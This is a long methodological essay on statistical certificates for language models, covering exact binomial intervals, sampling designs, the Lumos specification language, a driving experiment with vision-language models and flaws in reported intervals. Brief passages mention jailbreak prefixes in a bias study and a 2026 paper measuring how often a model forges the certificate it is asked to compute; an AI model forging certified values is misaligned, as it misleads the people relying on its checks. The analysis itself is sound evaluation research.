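Certification can leave a very large number of prompts untested. If a model stays safe in all 50 conversations drawn with equal probability from Wang and colleagues' ten billion, the exact interval still allows about 700 million harmful ones, and the certificate does not help find any of them.

Andrew Dickson's August 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* sharply distinguishes estimates from guarantees. Engineers can model how likely a bridge is to fail, but Dickson calls such figures "invariably just estimates and not guarantees". He also considers a guarantee that a DNA synthesis machine will never produce a dangerous pathogen much more interesting than an estimate that it will do so 1% of the time.

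Dickson was criticizing researchers such as Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who hope to prove facts about how AI systems behave in the physical world. One commenter thought he had caricatured some of the proposals. Zac Hatfield-Dodds criticizes similar ideas in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, describing verification schemes that depend on a complete understanding of biology as wildly beyond the state of the art. Neither man was discussing statistical certificates, so quoting them as critics of certification would be a mistake.

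Dickson's distinction nevertheless applies to certificates, though it counts only partly against them. He writes that researchers who wanted only very rough estimates of failure rates would be making "much more reasonable" claims. Certifiers deliver something close to that, with a stated margin of error. By his standard, it is sensible to produce certificates but wrong to call them guarantees, which is the weak form of the critique.

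Two of Dickson's other points complicate the comparison with proofs. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool on the software of the Perseverance Mars lander, and Dickson stresses that the resulting guarantee covered only bugs in the code, so the lander could still have crashed for many other reasons. Real proofs, like sampled tests, may therefore cover less than an outsider supposes. He also observes that customers cannot check that a proof about a chatbot describes the system they are using. A sampled test has an advantage here, since a customer who has the sampler and the judge can rerun it on the chatbot itself.

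The claim that researchers prove nothing about the model has at least one exception. For a study of privacy, Chaudhary and colleagues combined Lumos with a deterministic verifier that, for one prompt at a time, gives a guarantee about the model's whole distribution of answers. They therefore had to sample only the prompts. They concluded that Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under an adversarial distribution of prompts. The critics are still right that unsampled prompts go unexamined.

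In response to the fourth step, defenders of certification argue that a rate is the most informative result anyone can obtain for a large language model. This explains why researchers sample, but it does not make the result a proof.

### The word "formal"

The fifth step combines a claim about what "formal" describes with a prediction about how people will read it.

Older usage in engineering research supports the critics on the first point. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) reviewed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020 and classed testing as a non-formal verification method. Dickson likewise defines formal verification as deriving guarantees by deduction from fully specified rules, a definition that excludes sampling.

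Some recent papers on certificates separate guarantees by construction from statistical estimates. *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model can forge a certificate. In one arrangement, the surrounding software computes the certified quantity, so the model has no opportunity to write a false value. The paper reports no forgeries in this arrangement and omits a p-value because it "would mischaracterize a by-construction guarantee as a statistical one". For a second arrangement, which lacks this protection, it reports forgery rates with ordinary confidence intervals from 15 to 50 trials per condition.

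The certificates in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) concern individual outputs. One might establish that an answer's claims reach a coverage score of exactly 82.3%, given inputs from other models. The researchers call this computational verification and do not try to verify that a legal brief is sound or a diagnosis is correct. The certificates are narrower than a pass rate, but each is a definite statement about a particular answer, which a sampled interval never provides.

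The critics overreach slightly when they say that "formal" describes only the notation, because a theorem also guarantees the coverage of a certificate's exact interval. Defenders answer the fifth step by saying that this theorem makes the guarantee formal, and that the certificate makers openly call their bounds probabilistic.

If a coverage theorem is enough to make a result a formal guarantee, then a benchmark with randomly drawn questions and a valid confidence interval provides one too, and the label no longer separates certification from careful evaluation. Some evaluators already use the vocabulary this way. *CELEUS* uses "certifiable evaluation" for evaluation with confidence intervals that have guaranteed coverage. In *Certifiable Evaluation*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues offer formal guarantees for benchmarks, which depend on the assumption that a small number of underlying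 capabilities accounts for models' scores across tasks, apart from noise.

The prediction about readers has less support. In *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues warn that users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness can create security risks, but critics have offered no survey or experiment on how people understand certificates for language models. The papers' wording does give some cause for concern. In a 2026 abstract, Chaudhary and colleagues promise bounds on the probability that a model "correctly answers any prompt drawn from these distributions". A statistician will take this to mean one prompt drawn at random, but other people could easily take it to mean each prompt individually, which is the reading the fourth step rules out.

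In the December 2025 abstract for Lumos, Chaudhary and colleagues described a framework for "formally certifying" systems built on language models. In their abstract for a June 2026 workshop at a programming-languages conference, they wrote "statistically certifying" instead. They did not explain the change in the workshop abstract, and they still used "formal" elsewhere in the same period, including in the 2026 abstract on reading comprehension. If they adopted the workshop wording throughout, the weak form of the critique would mostly no longer apply.

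## Whether declaring the prompt population changes what can be inferred

An evaluator who draws 200 questions at random from a pool of 10,000 can compute a valid confidence interval because she knows that each question has a one in 10,000 chance of coming up on any draw. If a colleague picks his 200 by hand, he can't state that probability, because his choices depend on his judgement and on how long each question takes to mark. Certificate makers can state the probability of drawing each prompt whenever a sampler draws their prompts, and this is their best argument.

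### Known sampling and assumed sampling

Survey statisticians call her reasoning design-based inference. The randomness in her result comes from a procedure she designed, so the coverage of her interval follows from that procedure alone, with no assumption about the questions. They can vary widely in difficulty or include near-duplicates, and each draw still has a 94.1% chance of ending in a pass. *Propensity Score Propagation* (2026) gives probability surveys as an example of this approach, because their designers know each unit's chance of selection. The chances don't have to be equal. If her colleague had drawn his 196 easy questions and four hard ones at random within each group, he could have weighted the two pass rates by 0.9 and 0.1 to get an unbiased estimate, though an imprecise one with only four hard questions.

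In model-based inference, the analyst treats data that nobody selected at random as random draws from a larger population, usually an infinite one, and calculates the interval on that assumption. Student, who devised the t-test, reasoned this way in 1908. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) quotes his footnote conceding that this population "need not actually exist". Jerzy Neyman developed the design-based approach for surveys in 1934, but most other fields of statistics still assume infinite populations. *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach* (2025) calls such populations "largely allegorical".

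The two approaches can also describe different things, either a particular set of units or the wider population they might have come from. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026), which traces a recent machine-learning method back to survey sampling, treats both as sensible targets but warns that an interval for one may not have correct coverage for the other. Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy differ in the same way. NIST points out that two models can differ significantly on a benchmark's fixed questions but not on the wider population of similar questions.

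A certificate's interval is design-based because the sampler's code fixes the probability of every prompt, so it is valid for that distribution however odd the prompts are. But this holds only within a single specification, and most of the headline numbers combine many. The bias study averaged its bounds over 250 sentences, the conversation study reported medians over 40 cybercrime goals, and the Lumos privacy experiment used the first ten samples in its email dataset. Anyone who reads these summaries as statements about professions, cybercrime or emails in general is assuming, as benchmark users do, that the researchers' list represents the wider category.

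### Miller's imagined population

Miller openly takes the model-based route by assuming a super-population of unseen questions. He wants to measure the underlying skill, and he treats the score on any one list of questions only as evidence of that skill.

The assumption that questions are drawn independently must be modified when they come in groups, as MGSM's translated problems do. Anthropic's summary of the paper notes that many benchmarks have such groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages.

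Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. The evaluator first works out how far each question's score lies from the average. For every two questions in the same group, she multiplies their deviations. If the model tends to get both right or both wrong, most of these products are positive. She then adds them all up and enlarges the ordinary standard error (SE) accordingly:

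clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (sum of the products) / n²

Here n is the number of questions, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. Each group counts as one observation if its scores always agree, and the correction is close to zero if they are unrelated. The table gives Miller's results for real models, with standard errors in percentage points (for DROP, points on a 100-point scale). The last column converts each clustered standard error into the number of independent questions that would give the same precision.

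| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,040 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,850 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

The correction accounts for dependence between questions but not for how the questions were selected, because Miller still assumes that the groups of questions are independent random draws. If a reading test overrepresented easy passages, the clustered interval would be centred on the same inflated score as the ordinary one.

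One advantage of benchmarks with fixed questions is that the evaluator can compare two models question by question, which largely cancels out differences in difficulty. In Miller's example, where the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this cuts the variance of the difference between their scores by a third. Certifiers lose this benefit if they draw new prompts for each model. They can keep it by giving both models the same random draws, unless the sampler reacts to the models' answers.

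Evaluators who accept more assumptions can learn more from the same data. Keller and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks, estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, this gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging. Evaluators can also use the fitted model to run some checks on its assumptions.

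Karuturi and colleagues use assumptions to predict scores on tasks that nobody has run. They analysed 157 language models on 86 tasks and found that about eight underlying capabilities accounted for the pattern of scores. The coverage of their intervals came within 0.8 percentage points of the 95% target. They call these intervals certificates, so not every published certificate is design-based. Sampling could not have produced these predictions, because a sampling-based interval covers only the distribution that the researchers declared.

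### A specification as a program

Lumos is the fullest attempt to put a sampling design in writing. Chaudhary and colleagues complain that earlier work, including their own group's, described its specifications "informally or at best algorithmically", with the property under test tangled up in code for running the model. Their program for testing whether a vision-language model (one that accepts images as well as text) knows when a car should brake has 11 lines. In outline, it works like this:

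1. A command called estimateProb sets the error rate at 5%, the number of draws at 200 and the method as the exact interval.
2. The program picks what lies ahead of the car, either a road barrier or nothing.
3. It passes a one-line description of the scene, including heavy rain, to a driving simulator, which returns an image.
4. The model receives the image and the question "Is it necessary for the vehicle to stop here?"
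5. The program sets the correct answer to "yes" if it picked the barrier and "no" otherwise.
6. A judge compares the model's answer with the correct one, and a command called toEstimate records a pass or a fail.

The semantics define what each command does. The steps between estimateProb and toEstimate run 200 times, always from the same starting state, so every draw has the same distribution. The random number generator advances separately for each run, which keeps the draws independent. When the program picks from a list, each option's probability is its weight divided by the total weight. If all the weights are zero, the options are equally likely, and an empty list produces an error.

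Someone else who has the program can see that only two kinds of scene can occur and how each one determines the correct answer. They can also run it again with new random numbers and compare the intervals, or read the record of each run to find individual failures. In one record, the researchers found that Llava, shown a clearly visible barrier, answered that there was no need to stop because the road was clear. With an ordinary benchmark, they could rerun the same questions but could not draw new ones in the way the original questions were chosen.

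The program does not contain everything she needs. The programmer supplies the weights through a separate function, usually written in a language such as Python, so the printed specification may not show how often the barrier appears. The simulator and the judge are separate programs too. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that no automatic check can guarantee that an outside tool's output is correct. Lumos verifies only that the output has the right type, so a faulty simulator could leave out the barrier while the program still set the correct answer to "yes". The language also cannot enforce the rule that these tools keep no memory between draws.

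A known sampling design doesn't require Lumos either. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 plain-language descriptions of six specifications and asked for both Lumos and Python programs. After up to three rounds of refining the descriptions, they inspected the six Lumos programs and judged them all correct. The Lumos programs were about half as long as the Python ones, which the researchers found hard to check because of their length and low-level detail. That is a good reason to prefer Lumos, but a correct Python script with the same weights draws from the same distribution and supports the same interval.

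### Benchmarks that already sample this way

Some benchmark makers have published the programs that generate their questions, which gives them the same basis for an interval. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) does this for 44 reasoning tasks, from sorting lists to Sudoku. For each problem, a program picks settings, such as the length of a list, and a random seed, the starting number for a random generator. Solvers then confirm that the problem has one correct answer or list all the correct ones. This makes the judge more reliable than the bias study's detector.

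*ArgGYM* (2026) tests reasoning in which new arguments can overturn earlier conclusions. Its generator produced two problems for each of 720 combinations of task and settings, 1,440 in all. This is a stratified sample with equal weight on every combination, like a survey that interviews the same number of people in each region. *ARC-GEN* (2025) has a generator that can reproduce all of ARC-AGI-1, a well-known set of abstract visual puzzles, and write new puzzles that deviate from the originals as little as possible. It provides an actual population, whereas Miller had to imagine one, but its developers still had to decide which new puzzles count as similar.

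Other evaluators sample from a bank of questions. *InfiniteScienceGym* (Bentham and Srikumar, 2026) uses a simulator that turns a seed into an invented research project with folders and data files. A second program writes questions about the data and calculates the answers. Some questions have no answer, and the model should recognise this. The first 500 projects yielded 15,988 questions, from which Bentham and Srikumar sampled 500.

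The question sampling was sound, but the confidence intervals seem to be miscalculated. GPT-5.4's published accuracy is 49.2%, plus or minus 0.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. For 500 questions marked right or wrong, the usual margin is about 4.4 points, and a margin of 0.2 would take some 240,000 questions. Dividing by 500 instead of its square root gives roughly the published margin, which may explain the error. With the wider margin, GPT-5.4's interval overlaps that of Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 43.7%. A question-by-question comparison might still show a difference between the two models.

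Bentham and Srikumar also had other language models reword the questions to sound more natural. With one model's rewording, GPT-5.4 fell to 39.1% and Claude to 27.8%. Each set of wordings is a different population, and the choice of set changed the scores by far more than random sampling would.

These benchmarks support the critics' reply that a careful evaluator can have a known sampling design without a certificate. To interpret the interval, the evaluator needs to know how the test prompts were chosen. Certificate makers always know this within a specification, while benchmark makers know it only if they wrote a generator or drew from a bank at random. Even then, some sample few problems. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes tasks with a "near-infinite" supply of problems but generally averages over 20 random ones per setting. If a model solves ten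 of the 20, the exact interval runs from 0.27 to 0.73.

Freezing a random sample also weakens it over time. The design-based argument requires the draw to be independent of the model, and this holds for any model that existed before the questions did. Once developers can download the questions, a later model may have trained on them, in which case its score no longer estimates its pass rate on the generator's full range. Evaluators can solve this by drawing new problems from the ArgGYM generator. Certificates have the same weakness if evaluators reuse one published set of draws.

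In BeyondBench, Srivastava and colleagues shrink a problem when the expected answer would come too close to a model's output limit. Two models with different limits may therefore be given problems of different sizes, so their scores may apply to different populations even though the researchers know exactly how they sampled both.

### The size of the prompt space

A larger prompt space does not tighten the interval, though certificate makers often stress how many prompts their samplers can produce. The exact interval depends only on the number of draws and passes, so 188 passes out of 200 gives the same bounds whether the sampler chose among 10,000 questions or ten billion.

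If the evaluator never draws the same question twice, a smaller population gives a somewhat narrower error bar. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* explains that the variance is multiplied by 1 − n/N, where n is the number of questions drawn and N is the number in the population. For 188 passes out of 200, the usual error bar is ±3.3 points. If the model answers each question the same way every time, the error bar narrows to ±2.9 points for a bank of 1,000 questions and ±2.3 points for a bank of 400. For a bank of 10,000, it barely changes.

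Certificate makers can still fairly claim that a small sample is enough to estimate a pass rate over a space that nobody could test in full. But halving the interval's width takes about four times as many draws. In one of Miller's examples, an evaluator needs 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two models. The certificates for bias, reading comprehension, harmful conversations and driving used between 50 and 250 draws each.

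A large space of possible problems does reduce the risk that a model saw the exact test questions during training. Srivastava and colleagues estimate more than 10^15 possible problems for each task, so even if the training data contained almost 10^12 of them, the chance of an exact match would be below one in a thousand. But they put two of the tasks, the N-Queens chess puzzle and a logic task, only above 10^12, where the same calculation gives almost no assurance. The calculation also covers only exact copies, since the researchers consider it legitimate for a model to learn a general method from similar problems.

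A sampler can produce endless different prompts that all test the same thing, as happens in one of the Lumos experiments.

### The driving experiment

Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to certify two small open vision-language models, Llava-1.5-7B (2023) and Qwen2-VL-7B (2024). Their six specifications combined three questions about a driving scene with two kinds of weather. The table gives the 95% interval for the share of correct answers.

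| Question | Correct answer | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Always yes | Llava | 0.89–0.96 | 0.50–0.62 |
| | | Qwen2-VL | 0.78–0.88 | 0.03–0.10 |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Yes if there is a barrier | Llava | 0.19–0.30 | 0.58–0.71 |
| | | Qwen2-VL | 0.49–0.61 | 0.79–0.90 |
| Does a building block the route? | Always no | Llava | 0.58–0.73 | 0.48–0.63 |
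| | | Qwen2-VL | 0.76–0.88 | 0.81–0.91 |

The researchers emphasize that Qwen2-VL's accuracy on right turns fell from 83.2% in clear weather to 6.0% in rain, a drop they call catastrophic. The two intervals are too far apart for chance to explain the difference.

The sample size is probably misreported, though. The researchers give 200 for every specification, but no number of passes out of 200 makes 83.2%. A result of 208 out of 250 does, and it also gives the published interval of 0.78 to 0.88. Several other intervals in the table are too narrow for 200 draws. The conclusion about rain holds either way, and anyone with the program and the simulator could settle the question by running the program again.

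The larger problem is that the road is clear in every right-turn scene, so the correct answer to the question is always "yes". A program that printed "yes" without using the image would pass all 200 times and get an interval from 0.98 to 1, better than either model. A program that always printed "no" would do equally well on the question about buildings. These intervals would be valid, since both programs answer correctly every time, but they would be no evidence that the programs can detect a road.

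It is also unclear whether Qwen2-VL's wrong answers were dangerous. In the failure quoted in the paper, the model replied, "No, a right turn is not advisable. The visibility is poor..." The judge counted this as a failure because the expected answer was "yes". The abstract describes such responses as "incorrect and unsafe", while the body says that rain can make the model more cautious than necessary. Unnecessary caution is a fault in a driving assistant, but declining a turn in heavy rain is a different kind of error from driving into a barrier. The interval of 0.03 to 0.10 bounds how often the model answers "yes", and readers still have to judge how serious a wrong "no" is.

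The specification also leaves little to sample. For right turns, the researchers fixed the weather and the empty road, and they ran the models with greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable next token. All the variation between draws therefore comes from the simulator. The interval describes only the population of images the simulator generates, and a reader cannot tell from the Lumos program how those images differ.

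The braking question is a better test, because the right answer depends on what is in the image. But its results are also hard to interpret, because the printed program leaves the proportion of scenes with barriers to an outside function. If barriers appeared in half the scenes, a model that gave the same answer every time would score about 0.5, and Llava's interval in clear weather is far below that. If they appeared in three-quarters of the scenes, a model that always said there was no need to stop would score about 0.25, which fits Llava's result. A plain-language version of the program, which the researchers wrote for the test with Claude, makes the two kinds of scene equally likely, and in that case Llava did worse than a constant answer would have.

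The comparison between clear weather and rain is more informative than any single interval in the table. A program that always said "yes" would score the same in both, so Qwen2-VL's drop shows that the image affected its answers. Two fixed sets of a few hundred images would also have shown this. To test whether a model recognises an open junction, the researchers would need to include some scenes in which something blocks the turn. This would be easy in Lumos, since they derived the other five specifications by making small edits to the braking program. Drawing thousands more images of clear junctions would only have measured more precisely how often the model says "yes".

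## Whether exact intervals improve on ordinary error bars

An evaluator who has drawn prompts at random from a known distribution still has to choose a formula for the interval. Benchmark users who report error bars mostly use the normal approximation, and certificate makers mostly use the exact interval. For 188 passes out of 200, the endpoints of the two intervals differ by less than one percentage point. The difference is much larger when the sample is small and the model rarely fails, as in many safety tests.

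### Deriving the two intervals

Suppose a model passes k of n prompts, so that its score is p̂ = k/n. The usual error bar is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

This formula depends on two approximations. Scores from repeated samples follow a bell curve only roughly. The width of the curve depends on the true pass rate, which the evaluator doesn't know, so the formula uses the observed score instead.

Clopper and Pearson avoided both approximations by using the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of every possible number of passes in n independent draws. Their method tests each candidate pass rate by assuming it is the true rate, then calculating the probability of a count at least as low as the observed one and the probability of a count at least as high. It rejects the candidate if either probability is below 2.5%, and the interval contains every candidate that isn't rejected.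 Statisticians call this inverting a test.

Take 46 passes out of 50. At a true rate of 0.98, a model would pass 46 or fewer only 1.8% of the time, so 0.98 is out. At 0.97 the figure is 6.3%, so 0.97 stays in. The boundary is at 0.978, which is the upper end of the interval. The lower end is 0.808, because at that rate 46 or more passes would occur 2.5% of the time. In general, the ends L and U solve these two equations, in which C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n:

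Σ (j from k to n) C(n, j) × L^j × (1 − L)^(n − j) = 0.025

Σ (j from 0 to k) C(n, j) × U^j × (1 − U)^(n − j) = 0.025

The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, because it leaves that rate out only when one of two tests rejects it, and each test does so at most 2.5% of the time. The actual error rate is usually lower because counts are whole numbers. With 50 draws and a true rate of 0.98, rejecting at 46 passes or fewer gives an error rate of 1.8%, and rejecting at 47 as well would raise it to 7.8%. The test for too many passes never rejects 0.98, since even 50 passes out of 50 are common at that rate. The exact interval therefore contains 0.98 in 98.2% of samples.

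When every answer passes, the first equation shrinks to L^n = 0.025. The lower end is then 0.025^(1/n), and the upper end is 1.

### Fifty passes out of fifty

If a model passes all 50 prompts, p̂ is 1 and the estimated standard error is zero, so the usual error bar runs from 1 to 1. Taken literally, that would mean the model never fails. The exact interval runs from 0.025^(1/50), or about 0.929, to 1.

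With 50 draws, the best possible two-sided 95% certificate is 0.93 to 1.0, which is the interval printed for the bias study's best entries. An evaluator who needs only a lower bound could put the whole 5% error probability on that side and report 0.942.

Chaudhary and colleagues justified using 50 draws with an experiment on Mistral 7B, in which further draws changed the average bounds only slightly. Further draws matter more for a model that never fails, whose lower bound would rise from 0.929 with 50 draws to 0.964 with 100 and 0.996 with 1,000. Going from 50 to 100 draws halves the highest failure rate consistent with the certificate, from 7.1% to 3.6%. To certify a pass rate above 0.99, an evaluator needs 368 draws without a failure.

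Error bars of zero width are common when pass rates are high. A model with a true pass rate of 0.98 will pass all 50 prompts about 36% of the time, and the usual error bar then has zero width and misses the true rate. It also misses in the very rare cases when the model fails six or more prompts. The error bar's coverage is therefore about 64%, not the 95% the evaluator believes it to be.

The table gives the coverage of three 95% intervals in four situations. Each coverage is the sum of the binomial probabilities of every count whose interval contains the true rate. The Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927, also inverts a test based on the bell curve, but the width of the curve depends on each candidate rate instead of the observed score.

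| True pass rate | Draws | Usual error bar | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 50 | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| 0.98 | 250 | 87% | 96% | 98% |
| 0.995 | 592 | 79% | 97% | 99% |
| 0.90 | 1,000 | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The choice of interval hardly matters in the last row, with 900 passes out of 1,000. The usual error bar runs from 0.881 to 0.919 and the exact interval from 0.880 to 0.918, so their ends differ by less than 0.2 percentage points.

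The third row comes from *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001), which examines the usual interval for failure rates in industrial quality control. At a failure rate of 0.5%, the interval's coverage rises to 94.5% with 591 draws, then drops to 79.2% with 592. It drops because the error bar for a sample with exactly one failure just reaches the true rate with 591 draws and just falls short with 592. About 15% of samples have exactly one failure, so the error bars for all of these samples miss the true rate with 592 draws.

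Brown and colleagues found smaller jumps in coverage under less extreme conditions. With 100 draws, coverage is 95.2% at a rate of 0.106 and 91.1% at 0.107. They also checked textbook rules for when the usual interval is safe. One rule requires at least five expected passes and five expected failures, but it allows coverage as low as 87.5% even with an unlimited number of draws. A large sample alone therefore doesn't make the usual error bar reliable.

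### The 2025 case against the usual error bar

Bowyer and colleagues brought this criticism to language models in a position paper at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They accept the usual formula for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but note that the newest tests are often much smaller because expert questions are expensive. FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, had about 300 questions in 23 categories, and some categories had fewer than three. The AIME competition has 15 questions. They also argue that evaluators should treat each sub-task of a large benchmark separately, which also produces small samples.

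They tested the intervals on simulated results, for which they knew the true pass rate. They drew 100 pass rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They computed several kinds of interval for each set and counted how many contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% error bar contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results thousands of times, also fell short of 95%.

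The 92.5% figure is an average over all pass rates, including middling ones, where the formula does fairly well. Safety testers usually expect a pass rate near 1. When the true pass rate is 0.98 and the test has 100 questions, the usual error bar contains the true rate about 87% of the time.

The same faults appeared in real results from a 20-question test in which a model must spell out words by calling 26 tools, one for each letter. Some of the usual error bars had zero width, and others extended above 100%.

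Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements for ordinary error bars, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval. For the Bayesian interval, the evaluator treats all pass rates as equally likely beforehand, updates on the results, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the updated probability. For k passes out of n, this range runs from the 2.5% point to the 97.5% point of the Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution. Both intervals had close to the stated coverage in the simulations, even with few questions.

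They agree that the usual formula is sufficient when its assumptions hold, but say that evaluators cannot easily know in advance how many questions are enough, and that the alternatives work just as well on large samples. They also tested the Bayesian interval on models that were mostly very good or very bad, contrary to its starting assumption. The interval became too wide on small samples, but the problem faded quickly as questions were added.

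### Exact or merely good

Certificate makers can cite this paper against the usual error bar, but not in support of the exact interval they use. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval because they consider the exact one too wide in practice. Brown and colleagues call the exact interval "wastefully conservative". They make an exception for people who require that coverage never fall below the stated level, but add that better exact methods are available even to them.

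The exact interval is modestly wider than the usual one. The difference is about 1/n in both examples, or 0.005 for 188 out of 200 and 0.001 for 900 out of 1,000. At a score of 0.94, an evaluator would need about 230 draws to get an exact interval as narrow as the usual one from 200 draws. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) derives general formulas for the extra width and the extra draws.

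Certificate makers fit the exception, because they promise at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate is. The recommended alternatives provide about 95% coverage only on average. With 50 draws and a pass rate of 0.98, the Wilson interval's coverage is 92% (first row of the table). Brown and colleagues found that it falls to about 84% when the failure rate is 0.1765/n, where n is the number of draws. For 50 draws, that is a pass rate of about 0.9965. After 50 clean answers, the Bayesian interval runs from 0.930 to 0.9995, so with 50 draws it always misses a true pass rate above 0.9995. Brown and colleagues adjusted the ends of a similar Bayesian interval to fix this.

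Developers are most likely to advertise a safety result when their model has passed nearly every test, and at such pass rates the exact interval gives protection that the usual error bar does not. It improves less on the Wilson interval, since after 50 answers with no failures both intervals have a lower end of 0.929. With a thousand draws and a hundred failures, all three are interchangeable.

Benchmark authors could get the same gain without certification by computing the exact interval with the code that Bowyer and colleagues print. The coverage guarantee would still require independent draws. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated groups of related questions, the exact and Wilson intervals both fell short of the stated coverage.

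Exact intervals have a bigger drawback when the aim is to compare two models. The standard exact method inverts Fisher's exact test to bound the ratio of the models' odds of passing. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, this interval was infinitely wide in 17% of comparisons with 10 questions per model and 1.9% with 100. Certifiers instead rank one model above another when the two models' intervals do not overlap. For two intervals of equal width, that requires a gap of about 2.8 standard errors of the difference, while an ordinary 5% test requires 1.96. This rule rarely leads to a false winner, but it misses many real differences.

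### Two hundred and fifty certificates at once

The 95% confidence level applies to each certificate separately, and the bias study issued 250 certificates on the BOLD sentences for each model and type of prefix. Even if the researchers did everything correctly, up to 12 or 13 of the 250 intervals could be expected to miss the true rate, and nobody could tell which ones. The expected number is probably lower because the exact interval is conservative. If every sentence had a true pass rate of 0.98, we would expect four or five to miss.

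Intervals that miss the true rate are most misleading when someone picks out individual certificates. Suppose a model's true pass rate is 0.90 on all 250 sentences. On any one sentence, it has about a 0.5% chance of passing all 50 draws and earning the best possible certificate, 0.929 to 1. Over 250 sentences, the chance of at least one such certificate is about 72%. A developer who quoted it would be reporting a correctly calculated interval that does not contain the true rate.

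An evaluator who wants all 250 intervals to hold at once can divide the permitted error among them, a method called the Bonferroni correction. Each certificate then has an error rate of 0.05/250, or 0.02%. For 50 clean answers, this reduces the lower bound from 0.929 to 0.832. Restoring the bound to 0.929 would take 125 clean draws per sentence.

### What an average of bounds describes

In their main results, Chaudhary and colleagues averaged the bounds across certificates, which gave 0.80 and 0.96 for GPT-4 with altered jailbreaks. That pair is not a 95% interval for the overall pass rate. It is about as wide as an interval from 50 draws, although the researchers made 12,500.

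The overall rate on these sentences calls for a stratified estimate, in which each sentence is a stratum with its own sample. With 50 draws for every sentence and equal weights, the estimate is the plain average of the 250 scores. Its standard error is

(1/250) × √(Σ p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)/50)

where p̂ᵢ is the score on sentence i and the sum runs over all 250 sentences.

Suppose GPT-4 passed every draw on half of the sentences and 40 out of 50 on each of the rest. This pattern is invented, but it would give average lower and upper bounds of 0.80 and 0.95, close to the published ones. The overall score would be 0.90, with a standard error of 0.0025. The table compares intervals computed from these 12,500 draws.

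| What the interval describes | Interval |
|---|---|
| Average of 250 separate certificates | 0.80–0.95 |
| Overall pass rate on these 250 sentences | 0.895–0.905 |
| Overall pass rate on similar sentences | 0.888–0.912 |

The interval in the last row treats the sentences as a random sample from a larger collection, with each sentence as a cluster, so it also allows for differences between sentences. It is still about six times narrower than the averaged bounds.

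An evaluator could also make each of the 12,500 draws by picking one of the 250 sentences at random and then a prefix. The draws would then be i.i.d., and the ordinary exact interval would apply to the overall rate.

The averaged bounds are conservative, sometimes by a wide margin. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average bounds with random strings were 0.93 and 1.0. The highest possible lower bound is 0.929, so an average that rounds to 0.93 means at most about 50 failures in all 12,500 draws. Even with 50 failures, the pooled exact interval would put the model's pass rate on these sentences above 0.99. From the published bounds alone, a reader could reasonably conclude that the evidence allowed a failure rate of 7%.

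This caution makes differences between models harder to detect. The reading-comprehension study made 12,500 draws per model for each Wikidata5m setting, 250 for each of 50 specifications. For two models with pass rates near 0.7, a gap of two percentage points would be about 3.5 standard errors, which is strong evidence of a real difference on those specifications, but their averaged bounds would still overlap almost completely. That may be why the bounds for the full and compressed models overlapped in every pair, although the compressed models nearly always scored lower. A pooled comparison could have tested the researchers' claim about compression directly.

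### Stopping early

The exact interval's guarantee also requires the evaluator to fix the number of draws before seeing any results. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* charts how a 99% interval changes as a model answers the same prompt repeatedly. At a temperature of 0.7, the model gave no harmful answers, so the lower bound on the harm rate stayed at zero. At 1.0, it gave four, and the bounds jumped.

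An evaluator who watches such a chart can stop at a convenient moment, for instance after a long run without failures. Each interval on the chart would be valid if she had chosen that number of draws in advance, but the one she selects by watching the results is not. In large samples, if she recalculates a 95% interval at ten evenly spaced points, there is about a 19% chance that at least one of them misses the true rate. If she checks after every draw and is willing to continue indefinitely, she is certain to eventually reach an interval that excludes the true rate.

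She can plan for early stopping by scheduling five checks and using a 99% interval at each. All five intervals will then contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, so she can stop at any check. With 50 clean answers at the first check, her lower bound would be 0.899, compared with 0.929 for a 95% interval. The intervals proposed in the CELEUS paper allow her to stop at any point, not only at scheduled checks.

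Chaudhary and colleagues advise practitioners to draw more samples if they want tighter bounds. This is sound advice for practitioners who fix the number of samples before sampling begins, but those who add samples because the first interval was disappointing need a method that accounts for that choice.

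## Whether a certificate says more about real use

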